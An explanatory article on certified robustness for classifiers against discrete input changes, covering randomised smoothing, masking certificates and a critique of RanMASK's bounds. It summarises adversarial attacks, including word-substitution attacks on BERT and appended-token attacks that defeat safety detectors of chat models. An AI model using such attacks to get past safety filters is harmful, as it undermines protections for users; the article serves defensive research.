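# Randomised and de-randomised smoothing for certifying classifiers against discrete input changes

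## What is a robustness certificate, and what counts as a discrete perturbation?

Randomised smoothing is a method for building classifiers whose answer on a given input provably stays the same if that input changes by no more than a stated amount. It runs an ordinary classifier on many randomly perturbed copies of the input and returns the class with the most votes. De-randomised smoothing replaces the random draws with a set of copies whose votes can be counted exactly. Researchers first developed smoothing for images, where a change can be as small as a slight shift in brightness. Changes to text, executable files, binary records and graphs can't be made arbitrarily small, because each word, byte, bit or edge between two nodes either changes or stays the same. Guarantees for these discrete inputs are therefore based on the number of parts an attacker has altered.

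### Adversarial examples, threat models and certificates

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier in the ordinary way to label film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but when "discovered" replaced "found", it labelled the review as positive.

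The altered review is an adversarial example. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines one as an input x′ that is close to a natural input x but gets a different output from the model f. Formally, d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′), where d measures distance and ε is small. Such inputs are easy to produce in bulk. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that ranks the words of a text by how much the model's score changes when each is removed, then replaces the most influential ones with near-synonyms until the label changes. The program needs only the model's labels and scores. Against BERT, then a leading language model, it cut accuracy on film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing an average of 6.1% of the words, or about thirteen words in a review of average length.

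A model's robustness depends on the threat model, which is the set of changes to the input that an attacker is assumed able to make. A robustness certificate for an input x is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that those changes can produce. Because the proof covers every such input, it holds regardless of the attacker's skill. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the model, the certification scheme and the source of randomness. Certification methods of this kind are conservative. They may fail to certify an input even when no permitted change would alter its classification, so a failure to certify does not establish that an adversarial example exists.

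Most defences come without a proof. Their designers run the known attacks and report that these fail, but such reports have a poor record. Huang and colleagues recall that attackers defeated six of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, months before it opened, and thirteen more soon after.

Stronger attacks have also broken defences for language models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested defended chat models on 50 harmful requests, using a strengthened attack with full access to both model and defence. The refusal rate fell to zero under most of the deterministic defences. Defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the input seemed more robust, with refusal rates between 62% and 88%, but Chen and colleagues distrust those figures. They argue that an attacker who can append 20 tokens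 (words or parts of words) has enough room to make a harmful request look harmless to a safety detector, so true robustness should be low and the randomness probably just obstructed the attack's search.

A failed attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack may succeed, while a certificate gives a lower bound. Jia and colleagues measured both in experiments on film reviews. For a network trained with certification in mind, accuracy under attack was 75.0% and certified accuracy was 74.2%, so the true worst-case accuracy is known to within a percentage point. For a network trained on extra reviews with randomly swapped synonyms, the figures were 35.2% and 0.3%, so the true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between them.

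### Why nobody can check every case

With discrete inputs, the number of permitted changes is finite, so in principle one could run the classifier on every changed input. Suppose a text has 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and an attacker may change any five tokens to anything else. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose the five positions and 49,999⁵, or about 3.1 × 10²³, ways to fill them. That gives roughly 6.6 × 10²⁹ texts, which would take about 21 trillion years to check at a billion queries a second.

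Restricting the attacker to synonyms still leaves too many variants to check individually if every word may change at once. Under the synonym lists of Jia and colleagues, a film review in the IMDB collection has a median of 10³¹ permitted variants, and the worst case has 10²⁷¹. They also considered making the model treat all interchangeable words as one word, so that no swap could affect its output. This fails because chains of near-synonyms connect words with very different meanings. Of a 50,000-word vocabulary, 19,122 words would collapse into a single class containing "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

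Checking every possible change to an input is impractical even when each position has only two possible values. A record of 1,000 bits has about 8 × 10¹² variants that differ in exactly five bits, and Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* that the number of checks grows exponentially for a model known only through its outputs. With smoothing, Huang and colleagues needed on the order of 10³ queries to certify a malware detector against 128 edited bytes, whereas brute force would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸.

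### The smoothed classifier

Smoothing achieves this by certifying a different classifier from the one it starts with. The starting point is the base classifier f, an ordinary model. A smoothing distribution φ(x) is a rule for drawing perturbed copies of the input x, for instance by masking, which replaces randomly chosen tokens with a blank symbol. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often over those copies:

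g(x) = the class c that maximises Pr[f(z) = c], with z drawn from φ(x).

Let p_A be the probability that f returns the winning class on a randomly perturbed copy. Suppose the rule masks most of the words in the film review and f returns "negative" on 92% of the masked copies. Then p_A = 0.92, and g returns "negative". Replacing "found" with "discovered" may change f's output on the full text, but most masked copies hide that word and so are identical for the two reviews. The vote can therefore shift only a little, and the certificate relies on a bound on that shift.

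p_A cannot be calculated exactly for large networks, so the certifier estimates it from a sample and abstains, returning no class, when the votes do not clearly favour one class.

The certified radius is the largest distance within which the proof guarantees that g's answer on a given input will not change. It can differ from one review to the next, and some reviews may have none. To describe a whole classifier, researchers use certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius. Correctness is required because a classifier that returned "negative" for every text would have an unlimited radius on every input but would be useless.

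Heavier perturbation hides an attacker's changes more reliably, but past some point it also hides the information the classifier needs. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, blanked out all but 45 of the 784 pixels in each copy. The smoothed classifier still classified about 97% of the digits correctly, and for more than half of the test images they could certify the answer against any change to eight pixels or fewer. When they kept only five pixels per copy, accuracy fell to about 32%.

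### Kinds of discrete change

The table shows the changes that the literature on discrete certificates deals with, mostly on the sentence "the plot is thin".

| Change | Example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution from the whole vocabulary | the plot is Tuesday | Hamming distance |
| Substitution from a synonym list | the story is thin | number of changed words, or no limit on the number |
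| Insertion | the plot is very thin | edit distance |
| Deletion | the plot thin | edit distance |
| Bit flip | 0110 becomes 0100 | Hamming distance |
| Change to a contiguous span | the plot is thin zx qq 7 | length of the span, or changed tokens inside it |

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Many papers call it the ℓ0 distance. It suits bit flips, including changes to a graph's edges, because a graph can be written as one bit per pair of nodes, with a 1 if an edge connects them. It suits text badly when the attacker can add or remove words. Adding "frankly" before "the plot is thin" makes the two sequences different lengths, so the distance is undefined. If the model reads only the first four words, all four positions differ, although the attacker made one small change.

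Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another, which here is 1. For sequences of equal length it never exceeds the Hamming distance, so a certificate for three edits also covers any three substitutions. A certificate for only three substitutions does not cover even one insertion, which is a serious gap in malware detection because attackers commonly insert bytes into a file. Huang and colleagues let the user choose which of the three operations count. If substitution is excluded, replacing one word counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion.

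Synonym lists limit which words an attacker can substitute, but not how many positions can change. Jia and colleagues started with at most eight neighbours for each word, taken from word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart, and used a language model to filter out nonsensical swaps. Their attacker could change every word in a text. A certificate against these swaps neither implies nor follows from a certificate against five arbitrary substitutions, because the two cover different sets of texts.

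Researchers disagree about how well such lists preserve meaning. Human judges recruited by Jin and colleagues rated altered film-review sentences at 0.91 on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar). Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge individual word swaps from four attacks on BERT, and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Judging word by word is the stricter test, because a long sentence can keep its meaning despite a poor substitute, and that may explain part of the difference. Jin and colleagues themselves report a swap of "shows" for "testify" in a sentence about ransom money. The proof covers every word on the list, whether or not it is a good synonym.

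A contiguous span restricts where the changes can fall. In an image the span is a patch, such as a sticker on a stop sign. In a prompt to a chat model it is often a suffix of tokens that the attacker appends to the request. This restriction can greatly reduce the accuracy lost to smoothing, because the random perturbation only has to cover the part that the attacker can change. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports results for a classifier of combined text and images under uniform replacement, where a token is replaced by another drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. At a text corruption rate of 0.25 and without image noise, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was 32.38% when replacements could fall anywhere in the text, and 94.85% when they fell only on appended tokens. The higher figure depends on the assumption that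 the attacker leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

### Why smoothing, and where it came from

The main alternative is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on every number inside a network under any permitted change, and passes these bounds from layer to layer. It requires the network's weights, a bounding rule for each type of layer, and training that keeps the bounds tight. One film-review network of Jia and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 74.2% with such training and 0.1% without it. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the bounds widen exponentially from layer to layer.

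Smoothing only queries the base classifier, so the same proof holds for a network of any size or design. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that smoothing only requires changes before the input layer and after the output layer. It needs many queries for each input, though these can run in parallel. In practice, the base classifier usually also needs training on perturbed copies of inputs, since ordinary models tend to do poorly on them.

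The first certificates of this kind came from privacy research. Differential privacy randomises computations on a database so that changing one record barely shifts the distribution of results. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, applied this technique to images by treating an image as the database and its pixels as the records. This gave the first certified defence for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their guarantee was looser than necessary, as was an improved one by Li and colleagues. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the tight bound for Gaussian noise and named the method randomised smoothing. Adding Gaussian noise to a word or a byte is meaningless, but discrete versions of the method followed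 within the year. Lee and colleagues replaced values at random and obtained the first tight certificates for Hamming distance. Levine and Feizi masked values instead, which raised the median certificate on ImageNet from one pixel to 16. Certificates for edit distance arrived in 2023, when Huang and colleagues smoothed by deleting elements at random. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, later let the deletion rate vary with the length of the text. By 2025, Chen and colleagues were computing certificates for safety detectors built on large language models, including GPT-4o.

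## Why does averaging over random perturbations give a proof?

A smoothing certificate works because two similar inputs produce mostly the same perturbed copies. Suppose the smoothing distribution masks the word "found" in nine out of ten copies of the film review. Replacing "found" with "discovered" can then change only the votes from the remaining tenth. So if 92% of the copies of the original review are classified as "negative", at least 82% of the copies of the altered review must be too, and the smoothed classifier still returns "negative".

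This argument uses only the probabilities of the copies, so it holds for any base classifier and any kind of noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the guarantee for any two smoothing distributions and treats Gaussian noise as one example. However, subtracting everything the two sets of copies don't share is often too pessimistic. A sharper bound accounts for how much more likely each copy is under one input than under the other.

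### The worst classifier that fits the votes

Let x be the original input, x′ a changed one, and p(z | x) the probability of drawing the copy z from x. The chosen smoothing distribution gives p(z | x) and p(z | x′) for every copy, but the only information available about the base classifier is p_A. Lee and colleagues therefore consider every classifier that has this p_A and look for the one that returns the winning class least often on copies of x′. If even that classifier returns it more than half the time, the smoothed classifier must give the same answer on x′ as on x.

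Write h(z) for the probability that a hypothetical classifier returns the winning class on the copy z. For an ordinary network this is either 0 or 1. The problem is then to

minimise Σ h(z) p(z | x′), subject to Σ h(z) p(z | x) = p_A and 0 ≤ h(z) ≤ 1,

where both sums run over all copies. The actual base classifier satisfies these conditions, so its own vote on x′ can't be lower than the minimum.

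Chen and colleagues write this as a fractional knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of fixed capacity with divisible goods such as flour. Each copy z is an item with weight p(z | x) and value p(z | x′). The aim is to fill the bag exactly to its capacity, p_A, with the lowest total value. The solution is to add items in increasing order of value per unit of weight and take only as much of the last one as fits.

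Copies can be ranked by the likelihood ratio p(z | x′) / p(z | x), which is how many times as probable a copy z is when drawn from the changed input x′ as from the original x. The worst classifier returns the winning class on the copies with the lowest ratios, since these add the most to p_A relative to what they add to the vote on x′. Lee and colleagues invert the ratio and start from the highest, which gives the same order.

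Statisticians know this result as the Neyman-Pearson lemma, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who published it in 1933. Cohen and colleagues give a short proof. Let S be the set of copies whose ratio is at most t, with t chosen so that a copy of x falls in S with probability p_A. Compare the classifier that returns the winning class exactly on S with any other classifier h whose vote on x is at least p_A. Where h adds a copy from outside S, its vote on x′ rises by more than t times as much as its vote on x. Where h leaves out a copy inside S, its vote on x′ falls by at most t times as much. Adding up these differences gives

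(vote of h on x′) − Pr[S | x′] ≥ t × ((vote of h on x) − p_A) ≥ 0.

So no classifier with the required p_A can have a lower vote on x′ than the one built from S.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma concerns tests that decide which of two distributions produced an observation. It identifies the test that detects the second distribution most often for a given rate of false alarms. In smoothing, the two distributions are the distributions of the perturbed copies of x and of x′. A base classifier that returned the winning class on most copies of x and another class on most copies of x′ would in effect be a successful test. The certificate is a proof that no test with a false-alarm rate of 1 − p_A can detect half of the copies of x′.

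### One changed bit

In the simplest case, the attacker changes one bit of a binary record from 0 to 1. The smoothing distribution flips each bit with probability 0.2. The other bits have the same distribution under both inputs, so the perturbed copies fall into two groups according to the value of the bit the attacker changed.

| Value of the bit in the copy | Probability from the original | Probability from the changed input | Likelihood ratio |
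|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

Suppose p_A = 0.9. The worst classifier returns the winning class on all copies with a 0. These copies account for 0.8 of p_A and contribute 0.2 to the vote on the changed input. The other 0.1 has to come from half of the copies with a 1, which contribute 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The winning class keeps at least 0.6 of the vote on the changed input, so the certificate holds.

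With p_A = 0.85, only 0.05 has to come from copies with a 1. The guaranteed vote is then 0.2 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.4, which is too low to certify. Solving 0.2 + 4(p_A − 0.8) = 0.5 gives the threshold, p_A = 0.875. Below it, the actual base classifier may still be robust, but p_A alone isn't enough to prove it.

We can treat the classifier as a test that raises an alarm whenever it doesn't vote for class A. With p_A = 0.9, it raises false alarms on 10% of the copies of the original. The best test with this false alarm rate raises an alarm on half of the copies with a 1, so it detects 40% of the copies of the changed input. The classifier must therefore vote for A on at least 60% of the changed input's copies.

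Subtracting the unshared part, as with the film review, would give a much weaker result. The two distributions have only 0.4 of their probability in common, so subtraction would allow a vote of 0.9 to fall by 0.6, to 0.3. No classifier with p_A = 0.9 can lose that much, because it must return the winning class on at least half of the copies with a 1, and these copies are four times as probable under the changed input.

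### From one changed input to a certified radius

A certified radius has to cover every input within a given distance of the original. For independent bit flips, one calculation covers all inputs that differ from the original in the same number of bits. An unchanged bit contributes the same factor to p(z | x) and p(z | x′), so it cancels out of the ratio. The sorted list of ratios therefore depends only on how many bits differ. With two changed bits, the ratios are 1/16, 1 and 16, and the same procedure gives a threshold of about 0.969. With three changed bits, the threshold is about 0.992. A record with p_A = 0.98 therefore has a certified radius of two bits.

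Lee and colleagues compute these thresholds in advance, so that certifying an input only requires comparing its p_A with a stored table. The probabilities are too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so they used exact arithmetic on very large integers. An entry took about four days to compute for images of ImageNet size and less than a second for handwritten digits. Each entry needs computing only once, since it applies to any model that takes inputs of that size. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) later introduced a certificate whose computing time doesn't depend on the size of the input or the number of values each position can take.

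The guaranteed vote never falls as p_A rises. Chen and colleagues prove this by noting that multiplying a classifier's h(z) by a constant below 1 lowers its p_A without raising its vote on x′, so the guaranteed vote at the smaller p_A can be no higher. The certifier can therefore use a lower bound on p_A obtained from a sample, and the certificate remains valid, though its radius may be smaller.

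Requiring the vote on x′ to stay above one half works for any number of classes, because if one class has more than half of the votes, no other class can have as many. Lee and colleagues note that the resulting radius is tight for two classes, but may be smaller than necessary for more. In the one-bit example, suppose that p_A = 0.85 and no rival class has more than 2% of the votes. A rival's vote can at most quadruple, to 8%, while the winning class keeps at least 40%. The answer therefore can't change, even though 0.85 is below the threshold of 0.875.

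Using this extra margin requires an upper bound on the vote of every rival class as well as a lower bound on p_A. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of their theorem that uses both, but in their practical algorithm they assume that a single rival receives all the votes the winning class does not. Lee and colleagues also use this simpler rule, because the tighter one is statistically difficult to apply when the votes come from a sample.

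### Gaussian noise as the continuous case

For images, Cohen and colleagues draw copies by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ independently to every pixel value. They measure the change from x to x′ by its ordinary straight-line length, d. The likelihood ratio of a copy z is

exp((‖z − x‖² − ‖z − x′‖²) / 2σ²).

The squared terms in z cancel, so the ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction from x to x′. The copies with the lowest ratios lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, so the worst classifier is linear.

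The boundary has to lie where a copy of x falls on the winning side with probability p_A. That puts it at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Moving the input by d towards the boundary leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − d, so the guaranteed vote on x′ is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

This is above one half exactly when d < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.64 for a 90% vote and about 1.16 for a 99% vote. On the scale Cohen and colleagues use, a radius of 1 covers changing one pixel by its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

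*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) derives the same radius with a shorter proof. It bounds how quickly the smoothed vote can change instead of constructing a worst-case classifier. When the input moves by d, Φ⁻¹(p_A) can fall by at most d/σ, and the winning class keeps its majority as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) stays above zero.

### What differs in discrete spaces

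For discrete inputs, the likelihood ratio takes only finitely many values, whereas under Gaussian noise it can take any positive value. Lee and colleagues group copies by how many positions differ from x and how many differ from x′. An input with n positions has at most (n + 1)² such groups, so a computer can sort the groups and find the exact minimum, even though there are far too many copies to list.

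Because each group has a fixed probability, p_A usually runs out partway through one, as it did in the example when half of the copies with a 1 were enough. A classifier can return the winning class on some copies in a group and not on others, but an ordinary network can't return it on a fraction of a single copy. Chen and colleagues show that forbidding such fractions turns the task into a 0-1 knapsack problem, whose bound is at least as good and sometimes better. For instance, if the input were one bit, an ordinary classifier could only have a p_A of 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1, so knowing that p_A is at least 0.85 would prove that it returns the same class on both values. But the 0-1 problem can take exponentially long to solve for longer inputs, and Chen and colleagues use the fractional version in all their reported experiments.

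An attacker can only change a whole number of bits, so the certified radius for discrete inputs rises in whole-number steps as p_A increases. In the bit-flip example, raising p_A from 0.88 to 0.96 leaves the radius at one bit, whereas the Gaussian radius grows with every increase in p_A.

Some smoothing distributions also produce copies that only one of the two inputs could have generated. If a masked copy of the film review still shows "found", it can't have come from the review with "discovered". Its likelihood ratio is 0, so the worst classifier returns the winning class on all such copies first, and these votes add nothing to the guarantee for the changed review. If masking hides the changed word in nine copies out of ten, even a unanimous vote on the original guarantees the winning class only 90% of the vote on the changed review. Under bit flips or Gaussian noise, either input can produce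 any copy, so a true p_A of 1 would mean that the base classifier returns the same class practically everywhere, which gives an unlimited radius.

Continuous noise can have the same limitation if its range is bounded. Lee and colleagues analyse noise drawn uniformly between −γ and γ for each coordinate. The radius, measured as the total change across all coordinates, is (2p_A − 1)γ, which can't exceed γ even if the vote is unanimous.

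Gaussian smoothing can certify bits if 0 and 1 are treated as ordinary numbers, in which case changing r bits moves the input by √r. But the result is weaker than the one from the discrete calculation. Lee and colleagues show this by rounding each noisy value back to 0 or 1, which is equivalent to flipping bits at random. Noise with σ ≈ 0.59 corresponds to a flip probability of 0.2. At that noise level, p_A must exceed about 0.954 to certify one bit with the Gaussian formula, compared with 0.875 with the discrete calculation. The Gaussian requirement is stricter because the proof must also cover classifiers that use the unrounded values, which carry more information about which input a noisy copy came from.

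In their experiment on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, the discrete calculation certified an average radius of 3.46 pixels, compared with 1.80 for the Gaussian calculation on the same smoothed network. At a radius of four pixels, certified accuracy was 52.4% with the discrete calculation and 11.9% with the Gaussian one.

### What "tight" means

Both bounds are the best possible if p_A is the only thing known about the base classifier. Chen and colleagues call such bounds black-box tight. The calculation constructs a worst-case classifier that has the observed p_A and whose vote on the changed input equals the bound, so p_A alone cannot guarantee a higher vote.

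For a particular base classifier, the smoothed classifier may be robust far beyond the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example in which the input is a single number. The base classifier returns one class in an interval around zero and another class everywhere else, and the interval is just narrow enough that slightly more than half of the noisy copies of zero fall outside it. Moving the input in either direction puts even more copies outside, so the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every input. Yet p_A at zero is barely above one half, and the certified radius there can be arbitrarily small. For a linear classifier with two classes, by contrast, the Gaussian radius is exactly the distance to the nearest input that is classified differently.

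Lee and colleagues measured the gap between true and certified robust accuracy for their digit classifier by checking every possible change to one or two pixels. With one changed pixel, the true robust accuracy was 95.4% and the certified accuracy was 92.1%. With two, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%, a gap of about 15 percentage points. A better formula based on p_A alone could not close this gap.

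Knowing more about the model can give a tighter bound than the general one. Lee and colleagues show this for decision trees that classify molecules from 1,024 binary features. If a tree uses each feature at most once, a change in one branch doesn't affect the calculation in another, so a computer can find the worst change exactly by working up from the leaves. The resulting probabilities differed from those given by the general bound by an average of 0.358 for one changed feature and 0.402 for two, which is very large for a probability. But this method depends on the simple structure of the trees. The internal behaviour of large networks is much harder to describe, and Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to use extra information about them, such as a limit on how quickly a model's output can change.

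### The earlier route through differential privacy

Lecuyer and colleagues had obtained their certificates without looking for a worst classifier. They used the definition of differential privacy, with the pixels of an image as the records. If A is the randomised computation and x and x′ differ in one record, then for every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(x) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(x′) in S] + δ,

where smaller values of ε and δ mean that the two inputs are harder to tell apart. The same inequality holds with x and x′ exchanged. It also survives any further processing of the result, so the network that follows the noise can have any design. Lecuyer and colleagues apply the inequality once to limit how far the winning class can fall and once to limit how far a rival can rise. With p_B for the probability of the strongest rival, the prediction is robust if

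p_A > e^(2ε) p_B + (1 + e^ε)δ.

In the one-bit example, the largest likelihood ratio is 4, so e^ε = 4 and δ = 0. With two classes, the condition becomes p_A > 16(1 − p_A), so p_A must exceed 16/17, or about 0.941. The threshold from the likelihood-ratio calculation was only 0.875.

The condition is too strict because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. At p_A = 0.9, it uses a lower bound of 0.225 on the winning class's vote share and an upper bound of 0.4 on the rival's. These add up to 0.625, but the shares of the two classes must add up to 1. If the rival has at most 0.4, the winning class must have at least 0.6, which is the bound found earlier.

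For Gaussian noise there is a further loss, because a single pair of values for ε and δ only roughly describes the difference between the two distributions. With σ = 1 and p_A = 0.8, Cohen and colleagues' formula for this approach gives a radius of about 0.24, while the tight radius is 0.84. Li and colleagues narrowed the gap by using Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. In the background section of their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues describe worst-case analysis as the best-performing of the three approaches.

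## How does random masking certify against changed words?

Levine and Feizi developed random masking for images and called it randomised ablation. For each copy, they keep k of the n positions, chosen at random, and replace the rest with a blank symbol.

### The certificate for a fixed number of visible positions

Suppose an attacker changes d positions. As with the film review, votes can differ only on copies that show at least one changed position. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. Of these choices, C(n − d, k) avoid every changed position, so the probability that a copy shows at least one of them is

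Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k).

In the worst case, all of these copies vote for the winning class before the change and for another class after it. The winning class then loses Δ of the vote, so the answer can't change if p_A is greater than 0.5 + Δ.

If a text has 50 words, each copy shows five of them, and an attacker changes three words, then 1,533,939 of the 2,118,760 ways to choose the visible words avoid all three changes. This gives Δ ≈ 0.276, so p_A must exceed 0.776. The certificate holds whichever three words the attacker changes and whatever replaces them, so it covers misspellings and random words as well as synonyms.

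Levine and Feizi prove a second condition, p_A − Δ > p_B + Δ, where p_B is the vote share of the strongest rival. In the example, a winning class with only 70% of the votes would pass if no rival had more than 14%.

For masking, subtracting Δ gives the same bound as the likelihood-ratio calculation, whereas for bit flips the same kind of subtraction gave a much weaker one. Copies of the original that show a word that was changed have a likelihood ratio of 0 and make up Δ of the total, while all other copies have a ratio of 1. The remaining p_A − Δ therefore carries over in full to the changed text, and the bound is tight.

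Choosing k involves a trade-off, which Levine and Feizi measured on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The median radius here is the largest number of changed pixels at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

| Visible pixels | Accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 70 | 98.2% | 6 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

When few pixels are visible, showing more raises p_A quickly. Once nearly all masked copies are classified correctly, showing more mainly increases Δ, which shrinks the certified radius. The digits may be safer than the certificate shows. On a sample of 275 digits, Levine and Feizi's attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, while the certified median was eight.

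### Independent masking and the ceiling on the radius

A simpler rule masks each token independently with probability b. All d changed tokens are masked with probability b^d, and Chen and colleagues prove that the winning class keeps at least p_A − (1 − b^d) of the vote on the changed input. With b = 0.9 and three changed tokens, p_A must exceed 0.771, which is close to the 0.776 for five visible words out of 50. But this rule's threshold doesn't depend on text length, which is convenient for the safety detectors that Chen and colleagues certify.

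Even with p_A = 1, the guaranteed vote is only b^d. That falls to one half or below once d is large enough, so every masking rate has a maximum radius.

| Masking probability b | p_A needed for one token | p_A needed for three tokens | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | impossible | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.988 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.771 | 6 |
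| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.643 | 13 |

Choosing exactly five visible words out of 50 also gives a maximum radius of six, since Δ is about 0.487 for six changed words and 0.546 for seven. Knowing the rival's share doesn't raise this maximum, because with a unanimous vote the second condition becomes 1 − Δ > Δ, which also requires Δ to be below one half. Certifying even one changed word therefore requires masking more than half the text.

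For some base classifiers, an attack beyond this limit succeeds. Suppose a base classifier labels every masked copy of the original text correctly but switches to another class whenever a copy contains one of the attacker's new words. If the attacker changes seven words, more than half of the copies contain at least one of them, and the smoothed classifier's answer changes.

### RanMASK

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied randomised ablation to text under the name RanMASK. Because texts vary in length, RanMASK fixes the percentage of masked words instead of k. At a masking rate of 90%, a 43-word news item keeps four visible words. The base classifier is RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Both models were first trained to fill in masked words, and RanMASK uses the same mask symbol, so RoBERTa has already been trained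 on text with gaps. RanMASK then trains it further on texts with the intended share of words masked.

The certificate doesn't need a synonym list, unlike the one from Jia and colleagues, so the defender doesn't have to know how an attacker chooses replacements. Like other certificates for Hamming distance, it covers only substitutions.

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK on AG News, a collection of short news items sorted by topic, and SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They used 1,000 test texts from each, with 1,000 masked copies for each prediction and 5,000 for each certificate. The table gives their reported results.

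| Masking rate | AG News accuracy | AG News median radius | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

On these figures, certified accuracy is at least 50% for five changed words on AG News and for two on SST-2. Many of the words in a news item usually indicate its topic, so a handful is often enough to identify it. The sentiment of a sentence may depend on one or two words, and at 90% masking most copies hide them. Zeng and colleagues could not train a usable SST-2 classifier at that rate.

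They also argue that masking probably hides some of the attacker's words, and that those left visible are often too few to fool the model. This may explain resistance to real attacks, but the certificate can't rely on it, because the proof must hold even for a base classifier that switches class when a single changed word is visible.

*RobustMask* (2025) applies the method to text ranking by replacing a ranking model with a smoothed one that scores many masked copies of a text.

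### The unproven factor in RanMASK's certificate

Levine and Feizi's condition covers the case where every copy showing a changed word had voted for the winning class. Zeng and colleagues point out that the fraction of those copies that did, β, may be less than 1, so the winning class can lose at most βΔ. Their condition is therefore p_A − βΔ > 0.5, which is easier to meet.

This is a theorem for one original text and one changed text. But β depends on which words the attacker changes, and a certificate has to hold for every choice. A sound version would need the largest β over all sets of d positions, and a 50-word text has 19,600 sets of three. Zeng and colleagues instead average β over 200 random sets, find that the average is very close to p_A, and use p_A in place of β in their experiments. Their condition is then p_A(1 − Δ) > 0.5.

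Their measurement can't justify this step, because the average of β over all choices of d positions equals p_A for any base classifier. The two are equal because every masked copy with k visible words has the same probability, Δ, of showing at least one of d randomly chosen positions, whether or not it votes for the winning class. An attacker, however, can pick the words for which β is highest.

Suppose that p_A = 0.75 in the 50-word example with five visible words. The estimated condition gives 0.75 × 0.724 = 0.543 and certifies the text against three changed words. Now suppose that three words carry the sentiment, and that the base classifier returns the correct class whenever at least one of them is visible. The masked copies that show at least one of these words contribute 0.276 of the 0.75. If the attacker replaces all three words and all of those copies switch to the other class, the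 correct class is left with 0.474 of the vote and loses, so the certificate would be false.

So RanMASK's published certificates are estimates, not guarantees. In this example, a text with p_A between 0.691 and 0.776 receives a certificate that the theorem doesn't support. Sentiment classification is a likely place for such errors, since a few words often decide the label. Any particular published certificate may still be correct, because a real classifier may be far from the worst case.

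Setting β = 1 repairs the certificate without further queries. It restores Levine and Feizi's condition, which is a proven bound, but gives smaller radii. For a 43-word news item with four visible words, the p_A needed to certify five changed words rises from 0.836 to 0.902.

The reported radii also seem to be one too high. At a masking rate of 40%, each word is visible in about 60% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote guarantees the winning class only about 40% of the vote after one change, which is short of a majority. No text can therefore have a radius of one at that rate, yet the reported median is one on both datasets. The likely cause is the published pseudocode, which increases d while the condition holds and then returns the first value that fails. If the experiments used this procedure, the best medians would be four words on AG News and one on SST-2, before any correction for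 β.

*MaskPure* (2024), which has a language model refill the masked words before classification, follows a similar procedure and also replaces β with p_A. It reports a median radius of one word on AG News at a masking rate of 10%, where a changed word is visible in nine copies out of ten. It also claims that MaskPure at 10% masking performs about as well as RanMASK at 40%, which would save computation. The accuracies are similar, at 96.0% and 96.2%, but neither masking rate is high enough to certify a single changed word.

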